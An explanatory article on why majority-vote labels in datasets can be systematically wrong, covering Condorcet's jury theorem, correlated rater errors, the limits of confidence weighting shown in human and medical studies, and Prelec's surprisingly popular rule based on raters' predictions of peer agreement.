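# Detecting wrong majority labels from raters' confidence and their predictions of peer agreement

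## How a majority label can be systematically wrong

People who build datasets often ask several raters, who can be people or programs, to label the same item, such as an image, a sentence or a factual claim. A label is a rater's answer to a fixed question about the item, such as "true" or "false". The dataset builders then keep the majority label, which is the one that more than half of the raters choose, or the most common one when there are several options. In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026) call majority voting the most common way of combining labels, and add that it fails once incorrect labels begin to dominate.

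Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) give a simple example of that failure in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and most said yes, although the capital is Harrisburg. RetailWire, a trade publication relaying an interview with McCoy, reported that only a third of MIT students answered correctly. Most respondents may recall only that Philadelphia is a large and historically important city, while the minority probably know one more fact. Asking more people adds to both groups in the same proportions, so the share of yes votes settles near two thirds and the majority label stays wrong.

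Calling that label wrong assumes a ground truth, meaning a correct label that does not depend on how the raters vote. Raters' errors can be random or systematic. A rater who knows that Harrisburg is the capital but ticks the wrong box makes a random error. Such errors tend to cancel out because other raters slip on other items and in other directions. A systematic error pushes most raters towards the same wrong label, so it does not cancel out. The Philadelphia question was one of fifty, each naming the most populous city of a US state as its capital. Going by size alone is reasonable but fails on some of these items. A rater who did so would be right about Columbia, South Carolina, but wrong about Birmingham, Alabama.

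### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classical argument for trusting majorities goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the modern version. There are two options, one of them correct. Each rater is right with the same probability $p$, greater than one half, and the raters' successes are independent of one another. Then the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of raters $n$ and approaches 1. That probability is a sum over all the ways in which more than half of the raters can be right:

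$$M_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

With three raters who are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 0.441, which makes 0.784 in total. The same sum for other panels gives:

| Number of raters | Majority accuracy, each rater right 70% of the time | Majority accuracy, each rater right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
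| 1 | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 35.2% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 24.7% |

The right-hand column falls for the same reason that the middle one rises. Take a panel of $n=2m+1$ raters and add two more. The new votes can change the outcome only if the old panel split by a single vote. Both newcomers must be right to overturn a wrong majority and both must be wrong to overturn a right one, and the difference between those two probabilities works out as

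$$M_{n+2}-M_n=\binom{n}{m}\,[p(1-p)]^{m+1}\,(2p-1)$$

Only the last factor can be negative, and it is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. With 101 raters who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right on about 2% of items.

Raters who guess at random on a question with two answers should be right half of the time, so accuracy below that means something is pushing them toward the wrong answer. Prelec and colleagues observed this when art professionals judged whether a work's market price was above or below $30,000. Expensive works are rare, so a cautious professional who does not recognise a piece guesses the lower range. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of being correct, and the panel's majority vote was correct only 10% of the time. The professionals shared the same background knowledge about prices, so the majority vote counted that knowledge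 many times.

Majority labels can also be wrong when one label is rare, even if no cue misleads the raters. Suppose raters are independent and err at the same rate $\varrho$ (below one half) on both labels, and let $\nu$ be the share of items whose true label is the first of the two. Purificato and colleagues prove that the majority label then matches the best possible decision exactly when $\varrho<\nu<1-\varrho$. If raters err 30% of the time and a label is true of only 10% of items, a one-vote majority for that label is right about 21% of the time. Someone who knows the base rate can correct for this without learning anything more from the raters, which makes it easier to repair than the Philadelphia error.

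### Independence given the truth

Condorcet's independence condition is stricter than it looks, and most later work replaces it with a conditional one. Raters are independent given the truth if, once the correct label $Y$ is known, one rater's vote $v_1$ tells nothing further about another's:

$$P(v_1,\dots,v_n\mid Y)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(v_i\mid Y)$$

Votes cast in secret may still not be independent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, votes that do not influence each other can still have common causes, such as the same evidence, the same concepts, or the same hot and noisy room. If one rater errs, it is more likely that the circumstances are misleading and that other raters err too. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that in many expert panels the votes depend on shared evidence and reflect the truth only through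 it. Adding jurors then makes the majority more likely to read the evidence correctly, but the evidence itself may be misleading.

In an invented example, raters are right 80% of the time on five of every six items and 20% of the time on the sixth, which carries a misleading cue. Their overall accuracy is still 70%, but when one rater gets an item wrong, a second rater also gets it wrong about 47% of the time, compared with 30% if their errors were independent. The majority label is right 76.4% of the time with three raters and 82.6% with eleven, compared with 78.4% and 92.2% in the table above. Adding more raters can't raise this accuracy above 83.3%, because the majority's error rate on misleading items approaches 100% as the panel grows.

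We could restore independence by treating the misleading items as a separate class, within which the raters' remaining errors are unrelated. But each rater is right only 20% of the time in that class, so Condorcet's other condition fails. The encyclopedia presents this as a general dilemma. Independence is plausible only if we hold fixed nearly everything the raters have in common, but then most people will be wrong in some of the situations we hold fixed.

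The same example shows why high agreement does not prove accuracy. About 80% of the raters pick the right label on an ordinary item, and about 80% pick the wrong one on a misleading item. The votes alone don't distinguish the two cases, and the majority label has about one chance in six of being wrong, whether ten people voted or ten thousand. Agreement is still some evidence of accuracy. In simulations by Prelec and colleagues, majorities of 90% were right about 90% of the time and majorities of 55% did little better than chance, though these figures depend on the mixture of questions simulated. The strength of the evidence depends on how many votes a label would have won had it been false. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) gives the example of an answer that 80% of people would choose if it were true and 70% if it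 were false. This answer wins the vote either way, even though the votes are independent given the truth.

AI models used as raters can also agree on wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

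### Learning which raters to trust

An obvious remedy is to give more weight to the votes of raters who know more. If there are two labels, and raters err independently and are each equally accurate on both labels, the best weight for a rater with accuracy $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. One rater with 90% accuracy then outweighs five with 60% accuracy. However, it is difficult to find out each rater's accuracy when nobody has the ground truth.

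Dawid and Skene proposed the standard solution in 1979 for a problem involving patients' recorded answers. They described each rater by a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities that the rater gives each label for each possible true label. *CrowdAgent* (2025) describes the usual procedure for fitting the model, which alternates between two steps until the estimates stabilize. The first step uses the current estimates of the raters' matrices to compute how probable each label is for each item. The second re-estimates each rater's matrix by comparing the rater's answers with the currently estimated labels. The procedure commonly starts from the majority vote.

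This method works well on suitable data. Because the matrix has a separate entry for each true label, the method can detect that a rater says "yes" too readily and give that rater's yes votes less weight. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, found that it recovered true labels markedly better than majority voting. However, the raters in that study were simulated and erred independently of each other, as the model assumes raters do given the true label. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this assumption a simplified version of reality that has nonetheless proved very useful.

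Now suppose that the raters do share an error. Five raters label 100 items, half of them truly "yes" and half truly "no". All five are right on 60 items. On the other 40, split evenly between the two labels, four raters follow a misleading cue and answer wrongly, while the fifth, an expert, answers correctly. The four are therefore 60% accurate and the expert 100%. The procedure starts from the majority labels, which are wrong on those 40 items, so it estimates the four raters' accuracy at 100% and the expert's at 60%. The next round gives the four even more weight, so the 40 labels stay wrong and now look certain.

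A better starting point would not fix the result, because the wrong labels fit the votes better than the right ones. They require only one unreliable rater instead of four, and the model cannot represent the four erring together for one reason. With more items of the same mixture, the wrong labels' advantage in fit would only grow. With 5 misleading items instead of 40, the expert's estimated accuracy would stay at 95% and the method would do little harm on the other items, but it would still get those 5 wrong.

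Many models estimate raters' competence from their agreement across questions. McCoy and Prelec argue that these models still aim to find the consensus answer and measure expertise by closeness to the crowd. They also describe an extreme case in which the majority is wrong on every question and a small group is always right. A model that allows for reliably wrong raters may then classify the small group as reliably wrong and accept the majority's answers.

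Votes alone are not enough to determine which reading is correct. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows that votes from three or more informative raters are enough to recover each rater's reliability, provided that the raters are independent given the truth and the analyst fixes in advance which label is which. The second condition is necessary because the model predicts exactly the same votes if the two labels are swapped throughout and every rater's error rates are adjusted to match. Analysts usually choose between the two versions by assuming that raters are right more often than wrong, but a misleading item violates that assumption.

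Dawid and Skene's model can do worse than majority voting. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes a crowd in which some workers are experts on one type of item and know nothing about the other. The model uses a single confusion matrix for each worker, which does not fit these workers, and its error shrinks much more slowly than that of majority voting.

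### Two further questions

A labelling team can also ask raters how sure they are and how they expect others to vote. Confidence might help if the people who know the answer are also more certain of it. In the Philadelphia case, however, Prelec and colleagues found that those who said yes and those who said no were about equally confident, so weighting the votes by confidence did not correct the wrong answer. Raters' predictions can indicate whether their information is common knowledge, which confidence does not capture. People who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree with them, whereas people who said no expected to be outnumbered, presumably because they knew both the right answer and the tempting wrong one. In MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*, Prelec put the idea roughly as "people who expect to be in the minority deserve some extra attention", and his group's rule applies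 this idea by choosing the label that wins more votes than the raters predicted.

### Items without a ground truth

This applies only to questions that have a correct answer. The art study asked respondents to guess each picture's market price, which the researchers could check against the actual asking price. It also asked them to give the picture a thumbs up or thumbs down for whether they liked it, which has no correct answer. If most people dislike a painting, the minority who like it have not spotted an error, even if they predicted the vote accurately.

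Judgments of value, such as whether a reply is offensive, fall between these two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires only that the correct answer be fixed independently of who votes and how the votes are combined. It allows that a moral standard constructed by a society could meet this requirement, as long as the society constructed it before the decision. By the same reasoning, a written guideline can supply a ground truth for a value-laden label if the team settles the guideline before rating begins and it decides the case. If the guideline doesn't cover a case, or raters understand the question differently, a split vote may reflect two reasonable readings. The team then has to clarify the question before it can call either label an error.

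## What raters' confidence reveals and where it fails

A team that asks raters how sure they are needs a rule for combining the replies into one label. Suppose $n$ raters each label an item "yes" or "no", and rater $i$ states a confidence $c_i$, the probability that his or her label is correct. With two possible labels, confidence runs from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%. Let $q_i$ be the probability that rater $i$ gives to "yes", which is $c_i$ for a yes voter and $1-c_i$ for a no voter.

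### Three rules and one example

The simplest rule averages these probabilities and picks "yes" if the average is above one half:

$$\bar q=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i$$

A second rule adds up log-odds and picks "yes" if the total is positive:

$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{q_i}{1-q_i}$$

Each vote then has the weight $\log\frac{c_i}{1-c_i}$, which is the weight from the previous section with the rater's confidence on this item in place of their accuracy across items. If the raters' evidence is independent given the truth, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, $L$ equals the log-odds that someone with all the evidence would assign to "yes".

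The third rule compares the average confidence of the yes voters with that of the no voters and picks the label whose voters are more confident.

Take five raters. Three say yes, each at 70% confidence. One says no at 95% and another says no at 55%.

| Rule | Support for yes | Support for no | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 3 votes | 2 votes | yes |
| Average probability | 52% | 48% | yes |
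| Log-odds | 2.54 | 3.15 | no |
| Highest average confidence | 70% | 75% | no |

The rules disagree because they treat the rater who is 95% confident differently. Averaging probabilities is equivalent to weighting each vote by $c_i-\tfrac12$, so this rater counts 2.25 times as much as one who is 70% confident. Under the log-odds rule the ratio is about 3.5, and it grows without limit as the more confident rater approaches 100%. A single rater who claims certainty would overrule any number of others, so anyone using this rule has to cap the confidences. If the rater had said 90% instead of 95%, the log-odds rule would have returned "yes". The third rule would still have returned "no", because it ignores how many raters chose each label.

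When only two raters vote and they disagree, all three rules choose the more confident rater's label, so experiments on pairs apply to all three.

Log-odds also go wrong when the raters start from a shared belief. If everyone gives "yes" the same prior probability $\pi$ before looking at the item, every $q_i$ already contains that prior, and the sum counts it $n$ times. The correct total subtracts the surplus:

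$$L^{*}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{q_i}{1-q_i}-(n-1)\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The art professionals all assumed that expensive works are rare, so their answers would need this correction. But the analyst has to know $\pi$ to apply it.

### Calibration and discrimination

Raters' confidence can be good in two ways, calibration and discrimination. Raters are calibrated if the answers they give at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct labels from incorrect ones. A rater who is right on 70% of items and says "70%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but these ratings can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. Another rater with the same accuracy might say 99% when right and 90% when wrong. This rater is badly overconfident, but a cut-off at 95% would separate all the right answers from the wrong ones.

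Poor calibration is the easier fault to repair. If answers given with 90% confidence are right 75% of the time on items with known answers, the analyst can treat 90% confidence as 75%. This correction changes the averages and the log-odds. But if the analyst applies it equally to everyone, the raters stay in the same order of confidence, so when two raters disagree, the more confident one's answer is still chosen.

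Good calibration overall can also hide misleading items. The previous section described raters who are right 80% of the time on five of every six items and 20% of the time on the sixth. If they report 70% confidence on every item, they are calibrated across the whole set, even though they are wrong 80% of the time on the misleading items.

To settle a disagreement, confidence has to discriminate between people, which is harder than discriminating between one person's good and bad answers. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, measured both in a visual task. Students saw two brief displays and judged which of them contained an odd item. The measure was the gamma correlation, which compares correct answers with incorrect ones, two at a time:

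$$\gamma=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Here $C$ is the number of comparisons in which the correct answer had higher confidence, and $D$ is the number in which the incorrect answer did. Koriat found an average of 0.38 within a single person's answers, so the correct answer had higher confidence in 69% of comparisons. For answers on which two people disagreed, the average was 0.16, which corresponds to 58% of comparisons.

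### Confidence follows the common answer

Although confidence was only a modest signal of accuracy, using it to choose between answers improved accuracy in Koriat's visual task. Participants worked alone, and Koriat paired them afterwards. He rescaled their confidence so that habitually confident people did not dominate, then kept the more confident member's answer to each item. These answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of the pair. Taking the answer of the most confident of three people raised accuracy to 71.9%.

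In a second experiment, 60 students judged which of two European countries had the larger area or population. The more confident answers were right 81.4% of the time on area and 82.0% on population, compared with 78.4% and 79.7% for the better members.

In these experiments Koriat chose items to represent their domain, and most people got most of them right. He then reanalysed three experiments in which he had deliberately included many items most people get wrong. In two, students compared the lengths of irregular lines or the areas of shapes, and in the third they answered general-knowledge questions.

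| Task and type of item | Better member | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines, majority right | 81.6% | 85.0% | 77.1% |
| Lines, majority wrong | 25.0% | 17.1% | 34.2% |
| Shapes, majority right | 83.3% | 86.7% | 81.3% |
| Shapes, majority wrong | 28.1% | 22.5% | 29.7% |
| General knowledge, majority right | 80.6% | 85.6% | 74.7% |
| General knowledge, majority wrong | 23.1% | 19.2% | 26.5% |

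On items where the majority was wrong, the more confident answer was the worst choice in all three tasks. There were few such items (8, 16 and 13), and on general knowledge the shortfall against the better member was not statistically significant. On the general-knowledge questions that most students got right, those who answered correctly were more confident than those who answered incorrectly (80.5% against 66.8%). On the questions that most students got wrong, those who answered correctly were less confident (65.9% against 70.6%). In Koriat's example, the more confident of two people will probably be right about whether Norway's capital is Oslo or Copenhagen, but wrong about whether Australia's is Canberra or Sydney.

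His explanation is that people judge their own certainty by how consistently the evidence in their heads favours one answer. In his self-consistency model, a person draws a few cues at random from a pool that everyone shares, such as "Sydney is famous" or "Canberra has the parliament", and picks the answer that more of the cues favour. If $\hat p$ is the share of the drawn cues that point to the correct answer, confidence is

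$$\hat C=1-\sqrt{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}$$

Confidence is highest when all the cues a person draws agree and lowest when they split evenly. If 70% of the cues in the pool point to the wrong answer and each person draws three, about 78% of people will draw a majority of misleading cues and err, and 44% of those will have three cues that agree. The other 22% will answer correctly, but only one in eight of them will have three cues that agree. Average confidence is about 73% for the wrong answers and 59% for the right ones. Confidence follows the popular answer even though nobody knows what the others chose, because people who draw from the same pool tend to draw the same cues.

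The effect of relying on confidence depends on how many items are misleading. For lines and shapes together, taking the more confident answer gained 3.4 percentage points over the better member on items that the majority got right, and lost 6.7 points on misleading items, which the majority got wrong. At those rates, the rule improves overall accuracy as long as fewer than about a third of the items are misleading. This supports Koriat's advice that an observer who cannot tell the two types of item apart will generally benefit from taking the more confident answer. However, a team that wants to find wrong majority labels would lose accuracy on the items it is looking for.

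Koriat used 80 pairs of lines or shapes, and the majority was right on 56 of them. The people with the right answer were the more confident group on only 3 of the 24 pairs the majority got wrong, while those with the wrong answer were more confident on 10 of the 56 it got right. Replacing the majority label with the answer held at the highest average confidence would therefore have corrected 3 labels and made 10 correct ones wrong.

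A team could reverse the rule and trust the less confident rater only if it knew which items mislead, and even then the gain would be limited. The less confident answers in the table are right at most 34% of the time when the majority is wrong, because both members of a pair often make the same mistake. In *When Two Heads Are Better Than One and When They Can Be Worse* (2015), Koriat again found that the more confident answers were more accurate than the pair's better member when the majority was right, and less accurate when the majority was wrong.

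### Doctors' confidence

Koriat's participants were mostly psychology students, and he had picked some of the items to mislead them. In *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022) looked for the same pattern in medical experts. They reanalysed two datasets in which experts had judged the same images twice, months apart. In one, 102 radiologists read mammograms, and in the other, 13 radiologists and chiropractors read 300 X-rays of the lower spine. Follow-up research had established the correct diagnoses.

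The experts were more confident about cases on which their colleagues agreed more, whether or not the agreed diagnosis was correct. They were also less likely to change their minds about these cases, so a confident, repeated diagnosis is mainly a sign that other experts would agree. The evidence is weaker for cases the majority got wrong, because there were fewer of them, especially in the spine data.

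When an expert had given two conflicting diagnoses of the same case, Litvinova and colleagues kept the more confident one. This improved accuracy over the first diagnosis in cases that most experts got right, but made no clear difference in cases that most got wrong, where the self-consistency model predicts lower accuracy. In the spine data, the rule did no better than always keeping the second diagnosis. The repeated mammograms all came from women without cancer, so every error was a false alarm, and the results do not show how confidence relates to accuracy when most radiologists miss a tumour.

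A further problem in choosing between two doctors is that one may be much better than the other. In *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2016) studied this with 16,813 diagnoses by 101 radiologists from 182 mammograms, and 4,320 by 40 dermatologists from 108 images of skin lesions. They formed groups on paper and compared each group's decision with that of its best member. According to the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, one of their rules followed the most confident doctor and another followed the majority. The key condition for a group to beat its best member was that its doctors were similarly accurate. When their abilities differ too much, the society advises relying on the best diagnostician.

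Suppose one doctor is right 90% of the time, another is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 42% of cases, and the better doctor is right in 86% of those disagreements. Following the more confident doctor is therefore better than always following the more accurate one only if the more confident doctor is right in more than 86% of disagreements. If the two doctors were equally accurate, the threshold would be 50%.

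*Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* (2018) reports the same limit for pooled readings of spine X-rays. Groups were generally more accurate than their average member, but they were more accurate than their best member only when the raters had similar ability.

Results on confidence differ between two further medical datasets. Hasan and Trueblood (2022), in *The Wisdom of the Confident Crowd in Medical Image Decision-making*, asked medical professionals and undergraduates whether cells in images were cancerous. Taking the more confident of two people's answers raised accuracy from 72.4% to 78.5% for professionals and from about 66.5% to 70.0% for undergraduates, but a vote weighted by confidence did best.

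Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, found less benefit from using confidence. They used diagnoses from 260 general practitioners on nine written cases, and from 30 others who examined actors playing patients. In simulated groups of three to nine doctors, the most common diagnosis was more accurate than the most confident one. More confident doctors were more accurate on the written cases, but confidence and accuracy were unrelated when doctors examined the actors. Few doctors ever reported low confidence, which limited how well the ratings could distinguish good diagnoses from bad ones. Following only the most confident doctor also ignores the information in everyone else's votes. But even a vote among the three most confident doctors was slightly less accurate on the written cases than a vote of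 the whole group.

Pooling doctors' judgements can help even without confidence ratings. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) combined radiologists' decisions on whether to recall a patient for further tests. Both a majority vote and a quorum rule, which recalls a patient once a set number of radiologists vote to do so, caught more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than single radiologists. A study of skin lesions with 102 dermatologists and other professionals, summarised by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, also found that combining opinions improved diagnosis. A fair test of confidence therefore compares it with a vote of the same raters, as Blanchard and colleagues did, and not only with individual doctors.

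### Two questions with identical votes and confidences

The failures so far could be due to human weaknesses, such as overconfidence or a poor sense of one's own ignorance. Prelec and colleagues prove that confidence has a more basic limit, even for raters without these weaknesses. The raters in their proof know how likely each answer was before any evidence and how people would tend to vote if it were true. Each rater receives one piece of private evidence, votes accordingly, and computes confidence exactly by Bayes' rule. The number of raters is unlimited, so chance does not affect the vote shares.

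In a model of the Philadelphia question, "yes" has a prior probability of 7/12. It is false and receives 2/3 of the votes, but would receive 20/21 if it were true. In a second model, for the question about Columbia, South Carolina, "yes" has a prior probability of 1/3. It is true and receives 2/3 of the votes, but would receive 1/6 if it were false.

Bayes' rule gives a yes voter's confidence by dividing the probability that "yes" is true and the rater votes for it by the total probability of a yes vote. For Philadelphia that is

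$$\frac{\frac{7}{12}\cdot\frac{20}{21}}{\frac{7}{12}\cdot\frac{20}{21}+\frac{5}{12}\cdot\frac{2}{3}}=\frac{\frac{10}{18}}{\frac{10}{18}+\frac{5}{18}}=\frac{2}{3}$$

and for Columbia

$$\frac{\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{2}{3}}{\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{2}{3}+\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{6}}=\frac{\frac{2}{9}}{\frac{2}{9}+\frac{1}{9}}=\frac{2}{3}$$

The same calculation gives a no voter's confidence that "no" is correct. For Philadelphia it is

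$$\frac{\frac{5}{12}\cdot\frac{1}{3}}{\frac{5}{12}\cdot\frac{1}{3}+\frac{7}{12}\cdot\frac{1}{21}}=\frac{\frac{5}{36}}{\frac{5}{36}+\frac{1}{36}}=\frac{5}{6}$$

and for Columbia

$$\frac{\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{5}{6}}{\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{5}{6}+\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{3}}=\frac{\frac{5}{9}}{\frac{5}{9}+\frac{1}{9}}=\frac{5}{6}$$

The correct answer is "no" for Philadelphia and "yes" for Columbia. For both questions, two thirds of the raters say yes with 67% confidence, and one third say no with 83% confidence. Any rule that uses only votes and confidences must therefore return the same label for both questions, so it cannot be right about both.

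| Rule | Result for both questions | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | yes, with 2/3 of votes | wrong | right |
| Average probability | exactly 1/2 | undecided | undecided |
| Log-odds | no | right | wrong |
| Highest average confidence | no, at 5/6 against 2/3 | right | wrong |

The log-odds result is easy to check with three raters. Two vote yes with confidence 2/3, and each of their votes doubles the odds in favour of "yes", multiplying them by 4 in total. The third votes no with confidence 5/6, which divides the odds by 5.

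The two models differ in their priors, which the raters know and the analyst does not. With the prior removed, a yes vote on Philadelphia is weak evidence, because it is only 10/7 times as likely if "yes" is true as if "no" is true, while a no vote is 7 times as likely if "no" is true as if "yes" is true. Two yes votes and one no vote therefore favour "no" by about 3.4 to 1. On Columbia, the ratios are 4 for a yes vote and 2.5 for a no vote, so the same three votes favour "yes" by 6.4 to 1. An analyst who knew the priors could therefore answer both questions correctly.

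Prelec suggested in Scientific American's *Hive Mind* that the useful quantity is how sure people are "that they have unique information". Raters' predictions of the vote differ between the two models, and the method in the next section uses this difference to distinguish them.

### The general proof

The two models could look like a lucky coincidence of fractions, but Theorem 1 of Prelec and colleagues shows that the same ambiguity arises with any number of answers. Group the raters by the evidence that they received. Let $f_k$ be the observed share of raters in group $k$, and let $c_{ik}$ be the probability that this group gives to answer $i$. Now pick any answer $i$ and suppose that it is the correct one. The task is to find a prior $\pi_i$ for that answer, and a probability $w_k$ of receiving evidence $k$, that would have produced exactly these data. Bayes' rule requires

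$$f_k=\frac{c_{ik}\,w_k}{\pi_i},\qquad\text{so}\qquad w_k=\frac{\pi_i f_k}{c_{ik}}$$

The probabilities $w_k$ must add up to 1, which fixes the prior:

$$\pi_i=\left(\sum_k\frac{f_k}{c_{ik}}\right)^{-1}$$

Together, $w_k$ and the stated probabilities determine the rest of the model, which fits the data perfectly. Since we could have chosen any answer, the data are compatible with every answer.

This formula gives the two models above. The observed shares are 2/3 for yes voters and 1/3 for no voters. If "yes" is correct, yes voters give it a probability of 2/3 and no voters give it 1/6. The sum is $1+2=3$, so the prior for "yes" is 1/3, as in the Columbia model. If "no" is correct, yes voters give it a probability of 1/3 and no voters give it 5/6. The sum is $2+\tfrac25$, so the prior for "no" is 5/12 and the prior for "yes" is 7/12, as in the Philadelphia model.

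The construction divides by $c_{ik}$, so it fails if any group of raters assigns an answer zero probability. Among ideal raters, one person who is certain would settle the question, but this helps little in practice because real people sometimes claim to be certain and are wrong.

### Learning from items with known answers

The theorem concerns a single question about which the analyst knows only the votes and confidences. A team that has checked many past items can also use the results of those checks. Suppose that on 200 past items, about two thirds of raters said "yes" at 67% confidence and the rest said "no" at 83%, and that "yes" was correct on 150 of them. The best label for a new item with this pattern is then "yes", with a 25% risk of error. The team can use this estimate to decide which items to send for a slower second review, but not to identify which labels are wrong. The estimate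 holds only if the new items resemble the old ones.

Confidence can also help on average without such records. Prelec and colleagues compared several rules on 290 items about state capitals, general knowledge and skin lesions. Their figures imply that a confidence-weighted vote made about 15% fewer errors than a majority vote, and taking the answer with the highest average confidence made about 17% fewer. The second rule would have done worse than a majority vote on Koriat's lines and shapes.

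One plausible reason for the difference is that the correct minority has special knowledge in one case but not the other. Nobody has special knowledge of which irregular line is longer, so the people who answer a misleading item correctly have mostly drawn a luckier sample of the same cues, and they tend to be unsure. But someone who knows Pennsylvania's capital can be at least as confident as the majority.

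## How predicted agreement exposes a wrong majority

Prelec and colleagues call their method the surprisingly popular rule, because it picks the label that wins more votes than the raters predicted. Each rater gives a label and a vote prediction, which is an estimate of the share of other raters who will choose a given label. Nobody has to state a confidence. For an item with the labels "yes" and "no", the rule has four steps:

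1. Ask each rater $i$ for a vote $v_i$ (1 for "yes", 0 for "no") and for the predicted share $m_i$ of yes votes among the other raters.
2. Compute the actual share of yes votes, $V=\frac1n\sum_i v_i$.
3. Average the predictions of all the raters, whichever way they voted: $M=\frac1n\sum_i m_i$.
4. Choose "yes" if $V>M$ and "no" if $V<M$.

The difference $V-M$ is the prediction gap for "yes". The gap for "no" is $(1-V)-(1-M)$, the same number with the opposite sign. One label therefore has a positive gap unless $V$ and $M$ are equal, and that label is the surprisingly popular answer. Raters leave their own votes out of their predictions, while $V$ includes everyone's. This needs no correction because the yes share among each rater's peers, averaged over all raters, is exactly $V$.

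A majority vote compares $V$ with one half instead of with $M$. Under the surprisingly popular rule, a label can win with a minority of the votes if the raters expected it to get even fewer. In the art study, few people expected others to guess a high price, so the rule classified a work as expensive once about 25% of the votes were for the higher range.

Prelec and colleagues explain the idea with a biased coin. Suppose that 60% of people would say yes to a question if the answer were no, and 90% would say yes if the answer were yes. The majority says yes in both cases, so the majority vote doesn't show which answer is correct. But people who know these two figures, and are unsure which case they are in, will predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. If 60% then vote yes, that is lower than they predicted, so the answer is no.

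### Predictions in the two models

The previous section's models of the Philadelphia and Columbia questions have the same votes and confidences but different correct answers. In each model, let $a$ be the share of people who would say yes if "yes" were true, and $b$ the share who would say yes if it were false. The raters know both. A rater who gives "yes" a probability of $q$ predicts the average of the two shares, weighted by that probability:

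$$m=q\,a+(1-q)\,b$$

For Philadelphia, $a$ is 20/21 and $b$ is 2/3. Yes voters give "yes" a probability of 2/3, so they predict

$$\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac{20}{21}+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac{40}{63}+\tfrac{14}{63}=\tfrac67$$

No voters are 5/6 confident in "no", which leaves a probability of 1/6 for "yes". They predict

$$\tfrac16\cdot\tfrac{20}{21}+\tfrac56\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac{20}{126}+\tfrac{70}{126}=\tfrac57$$

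Two thirds of the raters are yes voters and one third are no voters, so the average prediction is

$$\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac67+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac57=\tfrac{12}{21}+\tfrac{5}{21}=\tfrac{17}{21}$$

For Columbia, $a$ is 2/3 and $b$ is 1/6. The raters give "yes" the same probabilities as before. Yes voters predict $\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac16=\tfrac12$, and no voters predict $\tfrac16\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac56\cdot\tfrac16=\tfrac14$. The average prediction is $\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac{5}{12}$.

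| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Yes votes predicted by yes voters | 6/7 (86%) | 1/2 (50%) |
| Yes votes predicted by no voters | 5/7 (71%) | 1/4 (25%) |
| Average prediction | 17/21 (81%) | 5/12 (42%) |
| Actual yes votes | 2/3 (67%) | 2/3 (67%) |
| Prediction gap for "yes" | −14 points | +25 points |
| Surprisingly popular answer | no | yes |

The rule gives the right answer to both questions, which no rule based only on votes and confidences can do. This is possible because the rule also uses the predictions, which provide information about how people would have voted if the other answer had been true.

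If raters also state their confidence, an analyst can even work out both shares. Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, describe a procedure that needs these extra answers from only two raters, one who voted yes and one who voted no. For Philadelphia, their replies give two equations:

$$\tfrac67=\tfrac23a+\tfrac13b,\qquad \tfrac57=\tfrac16a+\tfrac56b$$

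The solution is $a=20/21$ and $b=2/3$. The actual vote of 2/3 matches $b$, so the answer is no. For Columbia, the same calculation gives $a=2/3$ and $b=1/6$, and the actual vote matches $a$, so the answer is yes. The surprisingly popular rule does not recover these shares, but it works without raters' confidence.

The models also show how large a yes vote has to be before the rule accepts it. Yes voters predict more yes votes than no voters do, so the average prediction rises with the actual vote. If yes voters predict $m_Y$ and no voters predict $m_N$, "yes" wins when

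$$V>\frac{m_N}{1-m_Y+m_N}$$

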